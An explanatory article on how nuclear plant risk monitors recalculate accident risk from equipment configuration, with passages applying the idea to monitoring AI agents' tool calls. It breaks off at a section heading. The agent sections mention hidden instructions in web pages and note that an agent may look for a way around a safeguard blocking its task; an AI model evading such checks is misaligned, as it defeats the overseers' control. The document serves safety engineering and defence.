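# Risk monitors that follow a system's configuration, from nuclear plants to AI agents

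## What a risk monitor is and what it would mean for an AI agent

A risk monitor is software that recalculates the chance of an accident at a nuclear power plant each time the state of the plant's equipment changes. Plants need one because the danger of a job depends on what else is going on. Repairing a cooling pump is routine when a second pump is ready to take over, but dangerous when the second pump has also been taken apart or a storm threatens the power lines that feed the site. The same is true of software. A command that deletes a database does no harm in a test environment that a script rebuilds every night, but it can ruin a company if it runs against the live database and there is no backup.

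To engineers, a system's configuration is the part of its current state that affects its risk. For a nuclear plant, that means which equipment is available and how the operators have lined it up. Nuclear engineers have been calculating risk from configuration since the late 1980s. Attempts to do the same for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in software on their own) are recent, and much of their vocabulary comes from older kinds of safety engineering.

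### Risk and how engineers model it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American plants, defines risk by asking which accidents could happen, how probable each one is and how much harm it would do (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*). Practitioners often shorten this to frequency multiplied by consequence, summed over everything that can go wrong. The total is easy to compare with a numerical target, but it loses information. A program that destroys $10 of work every week and one that destroys $520,000 of work once in a thousand years both cost $520 a year on average, but hardly anyone would manage them the same way.

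Analysts answer these questions for a whole plant with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists the ways an accident can happen and calculates how often to expect each. Some countries call it probabilistic safety assessment, or PSA. Analysts use a model because serious accidents are too rare for past counts to give a good estimate. The model breaks each accident down into more common failures for which records exist, such as pumps that do not start and valves that stick.

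Every accident in the model begins with an initiating event, a disturbance the plant has to respond to, such as the loss of electricity from the outside grid. The safeguards come next, meaning anything that can stop the initiating event from causing harm. The NRC's 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* gives the example of a parachutist. The jump from the aircraft is the initiating event, and the main and reserve chutes are the safeguards. The jumper becomes a casualty only if both chutes fail.

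To estimate how likely a safeguard is to fail, analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that uses AND and OR logic to show which combinations of failures would disable it. The basic events at the bottom of the tree are single failures, such as "pump A does not start", each with a probability. Analysts stop at the level of detail for which they have data, rather than continuing down to individual bearings and bolts.

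A small plant with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. The plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years. Two backup pumps, A and B, can each do the whole job, and each fails to start once in a hundred attempts. Both draw their current from one electrical panel, which fails once in ten thousand. Backup cooling therefore fails if both pumps fail, OR if the panel fails. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events that is enough to cause the accident, and this plant has two of them: loss of cooling with failure of both pumps, and loss of cooling with failure of the panel. Loss of cooling with failure of pump A alone is not a cut set, since pump B still runs. Multiplying within each set and adding the results gives the accident frequency per year:

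0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 + 0.00001 = 0.00002

That is one accident in 50,000 years. The panel contributes as much to the risk as the two pumps together, and findings like this justify the work of building a PRA. The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, which is not always true in real plants.

Risk calculations for a reactor usually estimate core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of accidents per reactor-year (one year of one reactor's life) that badly damage the nuclear fuel. Large early release frequency (LERF) covers accidents in which radioactive material escapes from the containment building quickly, before measures to protect the people nearby have taken effect. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island counts toward CDF but not LERF, because a large part of the core melted but the containment held nearly all of the radioactivity.

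Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, give the American objectives as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. Plants mostly report core damage frequencies at or below the first objective, but how far below is unclear. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's survey, *Use and Development of Probabilistic Safety Assessments at Nuclear Facilities* (2020), gives a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 on one page and 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 two pages later. The agency warns against ranking plants by these numbers because the models differ in scope and assumptions.

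Siu and colleagues explain that regulators use CDF and LERF as stand-ins for harm to people because they are easier to calculate. CDF stands in for the risk of dying of cancer years after an accident, and LERF for the risk of dying soon after it. Gordon and colleagues found that some countries define a large release by a quantity of radioactive caesium and others by its effects, such as the long-term relocation of residents. A risk model for an AI agent would also need a stand-in, perhaps the permanent loss of live data, and somebody would have to choose it before any calculation could begin.

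### The average year and the present moment

A standard PRA gives the average risk over a year. It counts the time a pump is out of service for tests and maintenance toward the probability that the pump is unavailable, but it spreads that time evenly over the year.

Suppose that a crew in the invented plant takes pump A away for repair for 1 percent of the year, a little under four days. While it is gone, loss of cooling and failure of pump B are enough to cause an accident. The accident frequency rises to about 0.001 per year, fifty times the figure with everything in service. Because this is a yearly rate, four days at that level add up to an accident chance of about 1 in 100,000. Averaged over the whole year, the frequency is only 0.00003, because pump A is out for so few days. The average helps someone judge whether the plant's design is sound, but someone deciding whether a crew may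 open the electrical panel this afternoon needs today's figure.

At least one regulator limits the instantaneous CDF itself. Gordon and colleagues list a Dutch rule that it must never exceed 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The invented plant's average CDF would be well below that limit, but its instantaneous CDF would be ten times the limit for four days.

### Risk monitors since 1988

A risk monitor calculates a plant's current risk. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005) describes it as one application of a "living" PSA, a PRA that analysts keep up to date as the plant's design, its operation and the available data change. Operators and regulators use risk monitors to inform decisions about safe operation. *Application of Web-based Risk Monitor in Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2014) defines a risk monitor more precisely as a real-time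 tool for determining "the instantaneous risk based on actual plant configuration". A living PRA changes when engineers modify the plant or learn something new about it, whereas a risk monitor's output changes when a technician closes a valve, because the software then adjusts the affected basic events and solves the model again.

A plant's configuration can change for reasons other than scheduled maintenance. *Configuration Risk Management* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation for the power industry, also lists routine tests, sudden breakdowns, changes of operating mode and changes in the environment. Changes in the environment can raise the plant's risk without any action by its staff. Frost can freeze the thin pipes that lead to a sensor, and severe weather makes one initiating event, the loss of outside power, more likely even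 when every pump on the site works.

The first risk monitors went into operation in 1988. By the end of 2003 there were more than 110, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency expected over 150 once those under development had entered service. The agency's later publications do not update these counts, and its 2020 survey refers only to "a very large number of plants". Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, summarise a newer survey, of the position in 2024, in which the role of PRA is growing in all 22 countries that replied. This trend concerns the use of the models that underlie risk monitors and does not show how many monitors there are.

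Most plants use their monitors for planning. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, engineers typically consult the monitor to advise managers on which jobs to keep apart, when to schedule maintenance and how much risk has built up over time. The shift supervisor typically does not have it at their desk. The Tianwan plant in China went further in a trial that began in December 2013, putting a dedicated computer in the main control room and having the software collect equipment status automatically from the plant's information system. Operators saw a single value for CDF, with no margin of error. Zheng and colleagues count this among the system's limitations, and add that neither the plant nor the authorities had asked for more. The missing margin matters most near a limit, where a single value can look safe even though the range of plausible values extends well past the limit.

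### The configuration of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking a series of actions in software. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a fault in a website may read the source files, edit them, run the tests and put the new version online. The model requests each action, such as running a command, reading a file or sending a message, by issuing a tool call, and an ordinary program carries it out. A reference monitor (a term from computer security) is a program that checks each tool call before it runs and allows or blocks it.

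A reference monitor, unlike a risk monitor, allows or blocks actions, often according to fixed rules. A rule against deleting databases blocks a harmless deletion in a test environment as well as a ruinous one. The rule's author can refine it by adding conditions, such as which environment the database is in, whether a backup exists, and how old the backup is. Each condition brings the rule closer to a risk calculation done by hand. A risk monitor for an agent would do that calculation each time, using the current circumstances, and a reference monitor could use the result to decide whether to allow the action.

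An agent's configuration is its circumstances at a given moment. It has seven parts, and if any of them changes, the risk of the same tool call can change too.

| Part of the configuration | What it covers | A change that raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release of the AI model that chooses the actions | The supplier substitutes a release with no track record on this work |
| Tools | The kinds of action open to the agent | A developer adds a tool that sends mail outside the company |
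| Permissions | What the system's rules let the agent do | Write access replaces read-only access |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys within the agent's reach | Someone leaves a key to the live database in a project file |
| Data | The files, messages and web pages the agent works with | The agent opens a page in which a stranger has hidden instructions |
| Environment | The system on which the actions take effect | A setting points to the live system instead of the test copy |
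| Safeguards | Approval steps, reference monitors, restorable copies of data | Last night's backup failed |

Permissions and credentials are easy to confuse. An agent's own account may have no permission to touch the live database, but the agent may still find a credential that gives access to it. The backup in the last row is most like the pump under repair. Its failure changes nothing that the agent does or sees, but a mistaken deletion that would have taken an hour's work to undo is now permanent.

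According to Weglian, the nuclear method is useful to organisations that rely on redundant or diverse safeguards, can lose some of that redundancy during maintenance or testing, and have risks that a fault tree can quantify. (Where the risks can't be quantified, decision trees can still rate the state of each safety function.) A coding agent fits the first part of this description if several safeguards, such as an approval step, a restricted key and a backup, stand between a bad command and lasting harm. It is more doubtful that a fault tree can quantify the agent's risks. Pumps fail for physical reasons, and decades of records from similar pumps at many plants make it possible to estimate how often. An agent chooses its actions, so how often it issues a destructive command depends on the task, the text it has just read and the model version, and its owner may replace the model before seeing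 enough failures to estimate a rate. Unlike a pump, an agent may also look for a way around a safeguard that keeps it from finishing a task.

An agent's speed is a further difficulty. Engineers at a plant can calculate the risk of next week's maintenance schedule in advance and move a job if it is too high. An agent can change its own configuration with one command, for example by connecting to the live database, and its next tool call may follow within seconds, too soon for a person with a planning tool to assess the risk.

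A risk monitor for an AI agent would be useful only if someone could calculate the risk of the next action from the configuration accurately enough to act on the result. The accuracy needed depends on the use. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still show which of a hundred tool calls a human should look at first, provided that it ranks the dangerous ones highest. A fixed ceiling like the Dutch one requires the size of the number to be right as well as the order.

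## How a nuclear plant's risk monitor recalculates risk when equipment is out of service

In July 2026, Weglian, who manages the Phoenix risk monitor at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), taught how it recalculates risk. Staff enter what has changed in the plant. A table links each change to basic events in the fault trees, and Phoenix sets those events to TRUE (the failure has happened), FALSE (it cannot happen) or a new probability. It then recalculates the risk and displays it.

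### An invented plant with two diesels

The steps are easier to follow for a plant with a single accident sequence, so this example uses an invented plant with invented numbers. The plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, or once in twenty years on average. Two diesel generators should then start, and either can supply the plant alone. Each fails independently with probability 0.03, and both fail from a common cause, such as contaminated diesel fuel, with probability 0.001. If neither generator works, a pump that needs no electricity can cool the reactor fuel. The pump fails with probability 0.01.

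This plant has two minimal cut sets. One consists of loss of power, separate failures of both diesels and failure of the pump. The other consists of loss of power, the common cause failure and failure of the pump. Their frequencies add up to the CDF:

0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ + 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year

That is about one accident in a million years. The common cause failure is thirty times less likely than the failure of a given diesel, yet it accounts for more than half of the risk.

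### Linking equipment to basic events

A maintenance planner keeps track of equipment, such as diesel A, but a fault tree is made up of failures, such as "diesel A does not start", so somebody has to record which failures correspond to each piece of equipment. *Implementation of Risk Monitor at a U.S. Nuclear Power Plant* (Moreno, Tirsun and Trull, 2019) describes a database that links components, tests, weather and the way operators have lined up the plant's systems to failures in the fault tree. The plant has two reactors with a separate model for each. The models do not exchange data, so staff who take a shared system out of service have to enter the change twice.

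Engineers sometimes have to judge which basic event should represent a component that is out of service. *Risk Assessment of Outage Plans at Ringhals NPP Using RiskWatcher* (Bjereld, 2019) describes how engineers linked more than 1,000 components to basic events at the Ringhals plant in Sweden. In the model, a relief valve can fail to open or fail to close, with different consequences. The engineers chose failure to open to represent a valve that is out of service. For a miniature circuit breaker, they assumed that the whole cabinet fails, which overstates the risk.

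Other changes affect the role of equipment that still works, such as a pump that has moved from running to standby. The fault tree handles these with house events, which are switches that connect or disconnect a branch of the tree. Ringhals has 13 groups of them, covering, for example, which pumps are on standby and which electrical divisions are available. When a crew is about to lift the reactor's lid, one switch adds a dropped lid to the model's initiating events.

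Mistakes in the links can make the result wrong even when the PRA is sound. EPRI's *Review of Current Practices for Configuration Risk Management at Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) surveyed 45 plants, all but one American. About two-thirds had linked several hundred components, 22 percent had linked a few thousand, and 18 percent covered only major components or whole systems. Just over half had formally checked the links, about a third had checked them informally, and three plants had not checked them.

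The planner also has to decide whether a component counts as out of service. A pump under test may not start automatically, but an operator could return it to use in a moment. Moreno and colleagues' plant still counts such a component as available if an operator in the control room, or one stationed beside the equipment for that purpose, can restore it promptly by following a written procedure. The procedure must involve only one or a few simple actions, with no diagnosis or repair.

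### Removing average maintenance

An ordinary PRA includes basic events that treat maintenance as spread evenly over the year. Moreno and colleagues set all of these events to zero in the monitor, because the user states exactly which components are out of service.

Suppose the invented plant's last pump is out of service for 1 percent of the year. An average model raises the pump's probability of being unavailable from 0.01 to about 0.02, which raises the plant's CDF from 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. When a crew removes the pump, the CDF is 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times the CDF with everything in service but only 50 times the average CDF. Comparing with the average understates the increase because the average already includes part of the outage that the planner wants to measure.

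The choice of baseline matters most when the increase is modest. In an example from EPRI's *Review of Current Practices for Establishing Configuration Risk Management Thresholds* (2003), a plant has a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with no maintenance under way and 8 × 10⁻⁵ with average maintenance. A job that raises the CDF to 2 × 10⁻⁴ adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ measured from the no-maintenance baseline and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ measured from the average, which is a fifth less. For a job that raises it to 1 × 10⁻⁴, the increase shrinks from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. A job that raised it to 7 × 10⁻⁵ would appear to make the plant safer if measured from the average.

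Leaving average maintenance in the model can also overstate the current CDF. If a diesel is out of service and the pump is available, the pump's maintenance term still counts the pump as unavailable 1 percent of the time, which doubles the calculated CDF. Setting the maintenance terms to zero removes both errors.

American practice is to measure the increase in risk from the zero-maintenance level, which is the risk with nothing out of service. All 45 plants in EPRI's 2007 survey did so, and NRC tells inspectors to do the same in *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026). Weglian calls this level the "baseline", but the NRC document calls it "zero-maintenance CDF" and uses "baseline" for the risk with average maintenance. Comparing increases from two documents therefore requires checking which starting point each one uses.

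A model of average risk may contain other simplifications that have little effect over a year but matter on a given day. It can treat one pump as always running and an identical one as always on standby, even though operators alternate them. Bjereld reports that engineers at Ringhals had to remove such assumptions before converting the PRA for use in a monitor.

### True, false or a new probability

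When a component is out of service, the monitor sets the linked basic event to TRUE, which removes that event from every cut set that contained it. With diesel A out, the invented plant's longer cut set shrinks to loss of power, failure of diesel B and failure of the pump.

Setting the event's probability to 1 gives nearly the same result, but it can leave redundant cut sets in the list. If both diesels are out, loss of power and failure of the pump are enough to damage the core, so a cut set that adds the common cause failure to these two is redundant. A program that kept it would count some accidents twice and give 5.005 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Weglian (2026), in *Cut Set Analysis*, advises analysts to delete such sets. The usual formula for combining cut sets also counts some overlaps twice, even when every set is minimal. According to the same tutorial, this error is very small when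 failure probabilities are below about 0.001, but it can be significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets.

A risk monitor sets an event to FALSE when the plant's configuration rules it out. When Ringhals is in cold shutdown, for example, its monitor does this for every initiating event that applies only to other operating states.

The monitor needs new probabilities mainly for common cause failures. *A rapid modeling method and accuracy criteria for common-cause failures* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a system of four identical components, A to D. Component A can fail alone or together with any combination of the others, so the model contains eight events that disable it. When D is out for planned maintenance, the four events that involve both A and D can no longer happen, so the monitor has to set them to FALSE. Removing D doesn't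 change the overall probability that A fails, so the monitor also has to recalculate the probabilities of the other four events as for a group of three components.

In the invented plant, when diesel A is out of service for planned work, diesel B's total failure probability is 0.031, the sum of 0.03 for independent failure and 0.001 for the common cause event. If an engineer deleted the common cause event because only one diesel remained, the total would be 0.03 and the calculated core damage frequency (CDF) would be about 3 percent too low.

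The error is much larger if diesel A is out because it failed. Contaminated fuel may have stopped it, in which case diesel B will not start either. The common cause accounts for 0.001 of A's 0.031 probability of failure, or 3.2 percent. Until somebody tests B, its probability of failure is therefore about 0.032 + 0.968 × 0.03 = 0.061. The plant's CDF is then 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, twice what it is when A is out for planned maintenance.

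Zhang and colleagues note that staff usually test the remaining components after a failure, but that the plant generally needs a risk estimate before the test. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the first version of RiskWatcher, the monitor that Ringhals later adopted, treated all maintenance as planned. At the invented plant, treating a diesel failure as planned maintenance would halve the calculated risk in the hours after the failure.

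### Four configurations of the invented plant

Once the links and probabilities are in place, the monitor can recalculate risk quickly. The calculations below assume that all outages are planned. The probability that both diesels fail is 0.0019 (0.03 × 0.03 + 0.001), and the probability that the only remaining diesel fails is 0.031.

| Configuration | Calculation | CDF per year | Multiple of the CDF with everything in service |
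|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in service | 0.05 × 0.0019 × 0.01 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| One diesel out | 0.05 × 0.031 × 0.01 | 1.55 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 |
| Pump out | 0.05 × 0.0019 × 1 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| One diesel and the pump out | 0.05 × 0.031 × 1 | 1.55 × 10⁻³ | about 1,600 |

Removing a diesel adds about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to the CDF, and removing the pump adds about 9.4 × 10⁻⁵. Removing both adds 1.55 × 10⁻³, about 14 times the roughly 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ that a planner would get by adding a fixed penalty for each item. The sum is too low because the diesel's penalty is correct only when the pump is available to prevent 99 percent of the accidents that a missing diesel makes possible.

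Multiplying the penalties happens to work for this pair, since 16 times 100 is 1,600, but it fails for the two diesels. Having either one out raises the risk by a factor of 16.3, so multiplication predicts a factor of 266 with both out, but the model gives 526. A real plant has thousands of cut sets in which the same components appear in different combinations. No simple rule for combining penalties holds for all of them, so the monitor has to solve the model for the actual combination of equipment that is out of service.

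Planners use the recalculated risk to decide which jobs to schedule separately. Moreno and colleagues show a draft schedule in which a pump that feeds water to the steam generators and a pump that cools other equipment were to be out of service at the same time, which put the plant in a higher risk category. The planner had no reason to overlap the jobs and scheduled one after the other, so the plant stayed in the lowest category throughout. On the invented plant, overlapping one day of diesel work with one day of pump work adds 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ to the chance of core damage, compared with 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ for doing the same work on separate days.

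### When an accident becomes more likely to start

During a storm or when the grid is unstable, the monitor uses a higher frequency for loss of outside power. It makes similar adjustments for some maintenance, because work in the switchyard can cut the plant off from the grid and certain tests can accidentally shut down the reactor.

If a storm makes loss of power ten times as likely, every figure in the table rises tenfold. The invented plant with one diesel out then has a CDF of 1.55 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than its CDF with the pump out on a calm day.

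The multiplier is often a rough estimate. In 2007 about half of the plants in EPRI's survey multiplied the frequency of grid-related initiating events by a factor such as 2, 5 or 10, depending on the state of the grid. EPRI describes some of these factors as subjective choices recommended in studies of grid loss and others as estimates from a plant's own calculations. In the invented plant, choosing 10 instead of 2 multiplies the result by five, a larger change than most refinements to the fault tree would make. Plants also differed over when to consider severe weather. A severe storm warning was enough for 89 percent of them, but a storm watch, which comes earlier and is less certain, was enough for only 36 percent. One plant assumed a higher risk for the entire storm season when it planned work.

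The risk calculation needs a further correction when the plant is shut down. Ringhals spends 0.7 percent of an average year in cold shutdown before or after refuelling, and the average PRA scales down the frequencies of initiating events in that state accordingly. A monitor must instead use the rate that applies while the plant is in cold shutdown. The Ringhals engineers therefore multiplied each yearly frequency by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, and divided it by the number of hours spent in the state. For cold shutdown, this raises the frequency by a factor of about 140.

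Bjereld points out that the correction suits events that can happen at any hour, such as loss of the grid, but not events tied to one action. Ringhals therefore treats dropped heavy loads separately. However, its figure for overpressure combines system malfunctions with manual actions that staff perform once per shutdown, so the calculated risk does not rise during those actions and fall afterwards.

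Analysts leave an initiating event out of a PRA when its yearly frequency is negligible. An event during shutdown may fall below that limit only because the plant is shut down for so little of the year, even though it may be as likely in any given hour of shutdown as in an hour at full power. A monitor built on such a PRA underestimates the risk during shutdown. Seasonal hazards can also distort the figure, because an average model spreads the risk of extreme snow over the whole year, including July.

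### What the staff see

Phoenix lists the equipment that is out of service beside meters for the current risk, which can show it as a multiple of the risk with nothing out. Other meters show how much extra risk has built up over time. Incremental core damage probability (ICDP) is the rise in CDF multiplied by the time spent in the configuration, in years. Both kinds of meter are useful because a small, long increase can matter more than a large, brief one. EPRI's 2003 example compares a job that raises the CDF by 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for two hours with one that raises it by 5 × 10⁻⁵ for twelve. The longer job adds twice as much to the chance of core damage, although its peak is lower. Monitors usually convert these numbers into colours, which determine what precautions the plant takes.

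Phoenix can also assess the plant without calculating a probability. Engineers draw a decision tree for each safety function, such as removing heat from the core or supplying electricity. The path through the tree usually depends on how many sets of equipment can still perform the function. If a function needs N sets, a plant with one spare has N+1, and a plant with N−1 cannot perform it. In EPRI's 2007 survey, about 60 percent of plants used such a method, and nine in ten of those rated a function by counting the sets still available. The plant that Moreno and colleagues describe relies on these trees during shutdowns, when the number of safeguards a function requires can also depend on how soon the water around the fuel would boil if cooling stopped.

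In the invented plant, electricity is at N+1 with both diesels available and at N with one out. The last pump has no spare, so its function drops from N to N−1 when a crew removes it. Counting spares therefore ranks the pump's outage as riskier than the diesel's, as the calculation does. But the count doesn't account for reliability, so electricity would still be at N+1 if each diesel failed half the times it was needed.

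Many plants use both methods and act on the worse result. EPRI found in 2007 that almost none had matched the limits of one method to those of the other. One utility had done so at some of its plants but preferred not to, because it valued having two independent approaches. Keeping them independent is reasonable if the trees cover equipment and conditions that the PRA leaves out, though the two methods will then sometimes give different results for the same plant configuration.

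### What to restore first and what to protect

Staff need to know which component to restore first and which one they must not lose next. Analysts use importance measures to identify both. These measures compare the plant's current risk with its risk after a single change to the model.

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the risk with a component failed, divided by the current risk. With everything in service, it is 100 for the invented plant's pump and 16 for either diesel. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the current risk that involves a given failure. It is 0.47 for one diesel failing on its own, so preventing that failure entirely would remove less than half of the risk. Weglian's tutorial on cut sets explains that making a component more reliable does not lower its RAW, because the calculation starts with the component already failed. Only another safeguard, such as a third diesel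 or a procedure for doing the job by hand, makes losing the component less serious.

RAW values depend on the plant's configuration. When diesel A is out for maintenance, the RAW of diesel B doubles from 16 to 32. The pump's RAW stays at 100, but it now multiplies a risk that is sixteen times as high. A supervisor should therefore postpone work on the pump and diesel B until diesel A is back in service.

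For equipment out of service, the monitor calculates how far the risk would fall if each item were returned to service. Nuclear Engineering International calls this "restoration worth" in its description of RiskWatcher. With one diesel and the pump out, restoring the diesel cuts the invented plant's risk by a factor of 16 and restoring the pump cuts it by a factor of 100, so the pump looks like the priority.

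Repair times can reverse that order. Suppose one crew has to do both jobs, and the diesel needs 2 hours and the pump 20. If the crew starts with the pump, the plant spends 20 hours in its worst configuration, and the chance of core damage over the whole 22 hours is 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. Starting with the diesel lowers that chance to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, about a sixth as much. An importance measure ranks repairs by their results but doesn't include how long each one takes, so the planner has to compare complete schedules.

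RiskWatcher also calculates a "test worth", the reduction in risk from testing a component now. A standby component may have failed unnoticed since its last test, and a successful test rules that out.

### Speed and what a shortened list can lose

A real model takes far longer to solve than the invented one. The model of the Chinese plant that Zhang and colleagues used as their example has 48 event trees (diagrams of how an accident can unfold after an initiating event), 1,599 fault trees and 205 groups of components that can fail together from a common cause. Zhang and colleagues say a risk monitor should produce its result within one or two minutes.

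One shortcut is to solve the PRA once, store the list of cut sets, and change only the probabilities in that list. Two plants in EPRI's 2007 survey had in-house tools that worked on stored cut sets, and another used a look-up table. Nuclear Engineering International advises against relying on a stored list because it may be incomplete once the plant changes operating mode.

Before anyone uses the monitor, RiskWatcher instead runs a program called a compiler, which converts the whole PRA into a form that the software can solve quickly, without reducing its detail. When engineers correct the PRA, they run the compiler again, so they maintain only one model. Ringhals found this arrangement easier to keep up to date, although the PRA is more complex and harder to navigate.

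Zhang and colleagues save time by modeling a common cause group exactly only if it appears in any of the 500 largest cut sets. They treat the other groups approximately, provided that the combined error stays below 1 percent of the plant's core damage frequency (CDF). Their method added only about 12 percent as many new events and logic gates as the traditional method. In three test configurations, the CDF was within 0.3 percent of the full model's result. However, all three tests removed the same item, and its loss raised the CDF by only about 3 percent at full power. The tests therefore provide little evidence of the method's accuracy when several important components are out at once.

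Even a fast program cannot list every cut set of a large model, so it discards those below a cut-off, which was 10⁻¹³ in the Chinese example. This truncation is harmless while the discarded sets remain very unlikely, but taking equipment out of service can make them more likely.

Suppose the invented plant has a second accident sequence. It begins once in a thousand years and leads to core damage only if three safeguards all fail, each of which fails once in a thousand attempts. The sequence has a frequency of 10⁻¹² per year, so a program with a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ discards it. With one safeguard out of service the frequency is 10⁻⁹, and with two out it is 10⁻⁶, more than the plant's entire CDF with everything in service. A monitor that worked from the stored list would show no increase, because the list omits this sequence.

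Discarding cut sets also affects importance measures. A component that appears only in discarded cut sets seems to have no effect on risk, even if its failure would be serious. Weglian's tutorial on cut sets therefore warns that analysts may have to solve the model again with the failure event set to 1 to get an accurate RAW, especially for unlikely failures. Solving the full model for each configuration reduces the problem, because the program applies the cut-off after it has taken the missing equipment into account. Analysts still need to test the cut-off by lowering it and checking whether the answer changes. In EPRI's 2007 survey, 58 percent of the plants had not done this for the risk monitor's model.

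## What plants must record to keep a risk monitor current

A risk monitor calculates the risk of the configuration that someone has entered, which may differ from the plant's actual configuration. Plants must keep three kinds of data current for the calculation to stay close to reality. The configuration can change by the minute. Failure rates, such as how often a diesel generator fails to start, change over years as records accumulate. The logic that links components to accidents changes when engineers modify the plant, rewrite a procedure or find a mistake in the model.

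Four operators have described how they collect this data. *Use of Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Configuration Risk Management* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an unnamed operating plant in China. *Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant Units 1-4 Configuration Risk Management Application* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2024) covers the Chinese plant that began its monitor trial in 2013. The other two operators run Ringhals in Sweden and the American plant with two reactors.

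| Plant | Source of the configuration | Work by hand | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese plant | Equipment signals from the plant's information system | Users review every imported entry | Within an hour of an unplanned loss of equipment |
| Tianwan | Real-time plant data, isolation tickets, outage planning system | Operators enter unexpected failures | Within an hour of a failure, and before planned work |
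| Ringhals | Outage schedule, work orders and isolations; operating logs for the later review | Engineers correct equipment that the import wrongly removes | 120 and 30 days before an outage, and again afterwards |
| American two-unit plant | Weekly work schedule, equipment line-ups, tests, weather | Staff enter shared equipment in both models | Four weeks and one week before the work, and at each shift |

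An isolation ticket records that a crew has cut a piece of equipment off from its power or fluid supply so that people can work on it safely. American plants call this a tag-out.

### Reading equipment status automatically

At the unnamed Chinese plant, a program called RiskWatcher Connector reads equipment signals from the plant's information system. It uses a set of rules to translate them into the status of each component and sends the result to the monitor, which starts a new calculation. According to Chen and colleagues, the import causes almost no delay and most of the wait comes from the calculation, but they do not say how long that takes. Chen and colleagues advise users to review all the imported entries, even though in theory the process requires no operator action.

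The configuration can change again while a calculation is running. Zheng and colleagues explain that Tianwan's software then labels the result as out of date and notifies users when a new one is ready. To save time, the software reuses the stored result if the plant returns to a configuration already solved. It also calculates the current risk before handling requests from planners.

Two failures at Tianwan Unit 1 in April 2023 show that people still have to enter some changes. On 24 April, a valve in an emergency cooling system did not open during a routine test. Three days later, an emergency feedwater pump did not start during another test. Zhao and colleagues report that operators stabilised the reactor and then entered the failures in the monitor within an hour, although the monitor has a direct link to the plant's data. The paper does not explain why the link was not enough. One likely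 reason is that a standby pump is stopped whether it is ready or broken, so a signal that it is stopped does not reveal the fault.

The risk monitor also needs the reason for an outage, because a signal that a valve is unavailable does not distinguish a defect from planned maintenance. Tianwan's staff calculated the chance of a common cause failure for both faults because each component had a backup.

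The pump was out of service for a little over four hours. During that time the CDF rose from 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, which gives an ICDP of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. This figure covers only the time after the failed test. If the pump had broken two weeks earlier, the true ICDP would be about 80 times as high. That would still be negligible at Tianwan, but a plant that adds up its risk over a year has to decide when an undetected failure began.

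### How much a late entry matters

Chinese policy requires plants to assess an unplanned loss of equipment within an hour, because the result determines what they do next. In the limits that Chen and colleagues set out, the yellow zone begins when the CDF or LERF reaches twice its baseline, and the red zone begins at a CDF of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. If an unexpected failure puts the plant in the yellow zone, staff should finish the repair as soon as possible and take extra precautions if necessary. If it puts the plant in the red zone, they must act immediately, including shutting down a reactor that is at power. For planned maintenance in the yellow zone, staff must consider factors that the model cannot quantify and take measures against the risk. They may not deliberately enter the red zone for planned maintenance.

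In the yellow zone the plant also calculates an allowed configuration time, which is how long it can stay in its current configuration before the ICDP reaches 1 in a million. A similar limit applies to large early releases, and the plant uses the shorter of the two times. Staff can extend this time up to tenfold after evaluating the risk and taking measures to manage it. A tenfold extension brings the ICDP to 1 in 100,000, where the red zone for accumulated risk begins.

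The invented plant with two diesels and a pump could run for 25 days with one diesel out, or for almost four days with the pump out. With one diesel and the pump both out, its CDF is 1.55 × 10⁻³, in the red zone. Each hour in that state adds 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to the chance of core damage, about a sixth of the one-in-a-million allowance. If nobody acted until the assessment was complete, a one-hour deadline would keep the plant within the allowance, but a 24-hour deadline would let it reach four times the allowance.

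Some American plants have had deadlines that long. In EPRI's 2007 survey, about a quarter of the plants allowed 24 hours to reassess risk after an unplanned change, though they usually took much less. Three plants allowed two hours, and 44 percent required the assessment as soon as possible after operators had stabilised the plant. NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026) sets no deadline in hours. Inspectors check that staff assess the risk promptly and, where practicable, before they change the configuration again, but the assessment must not delay making the plant safe.

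### Planning an outage from work orders

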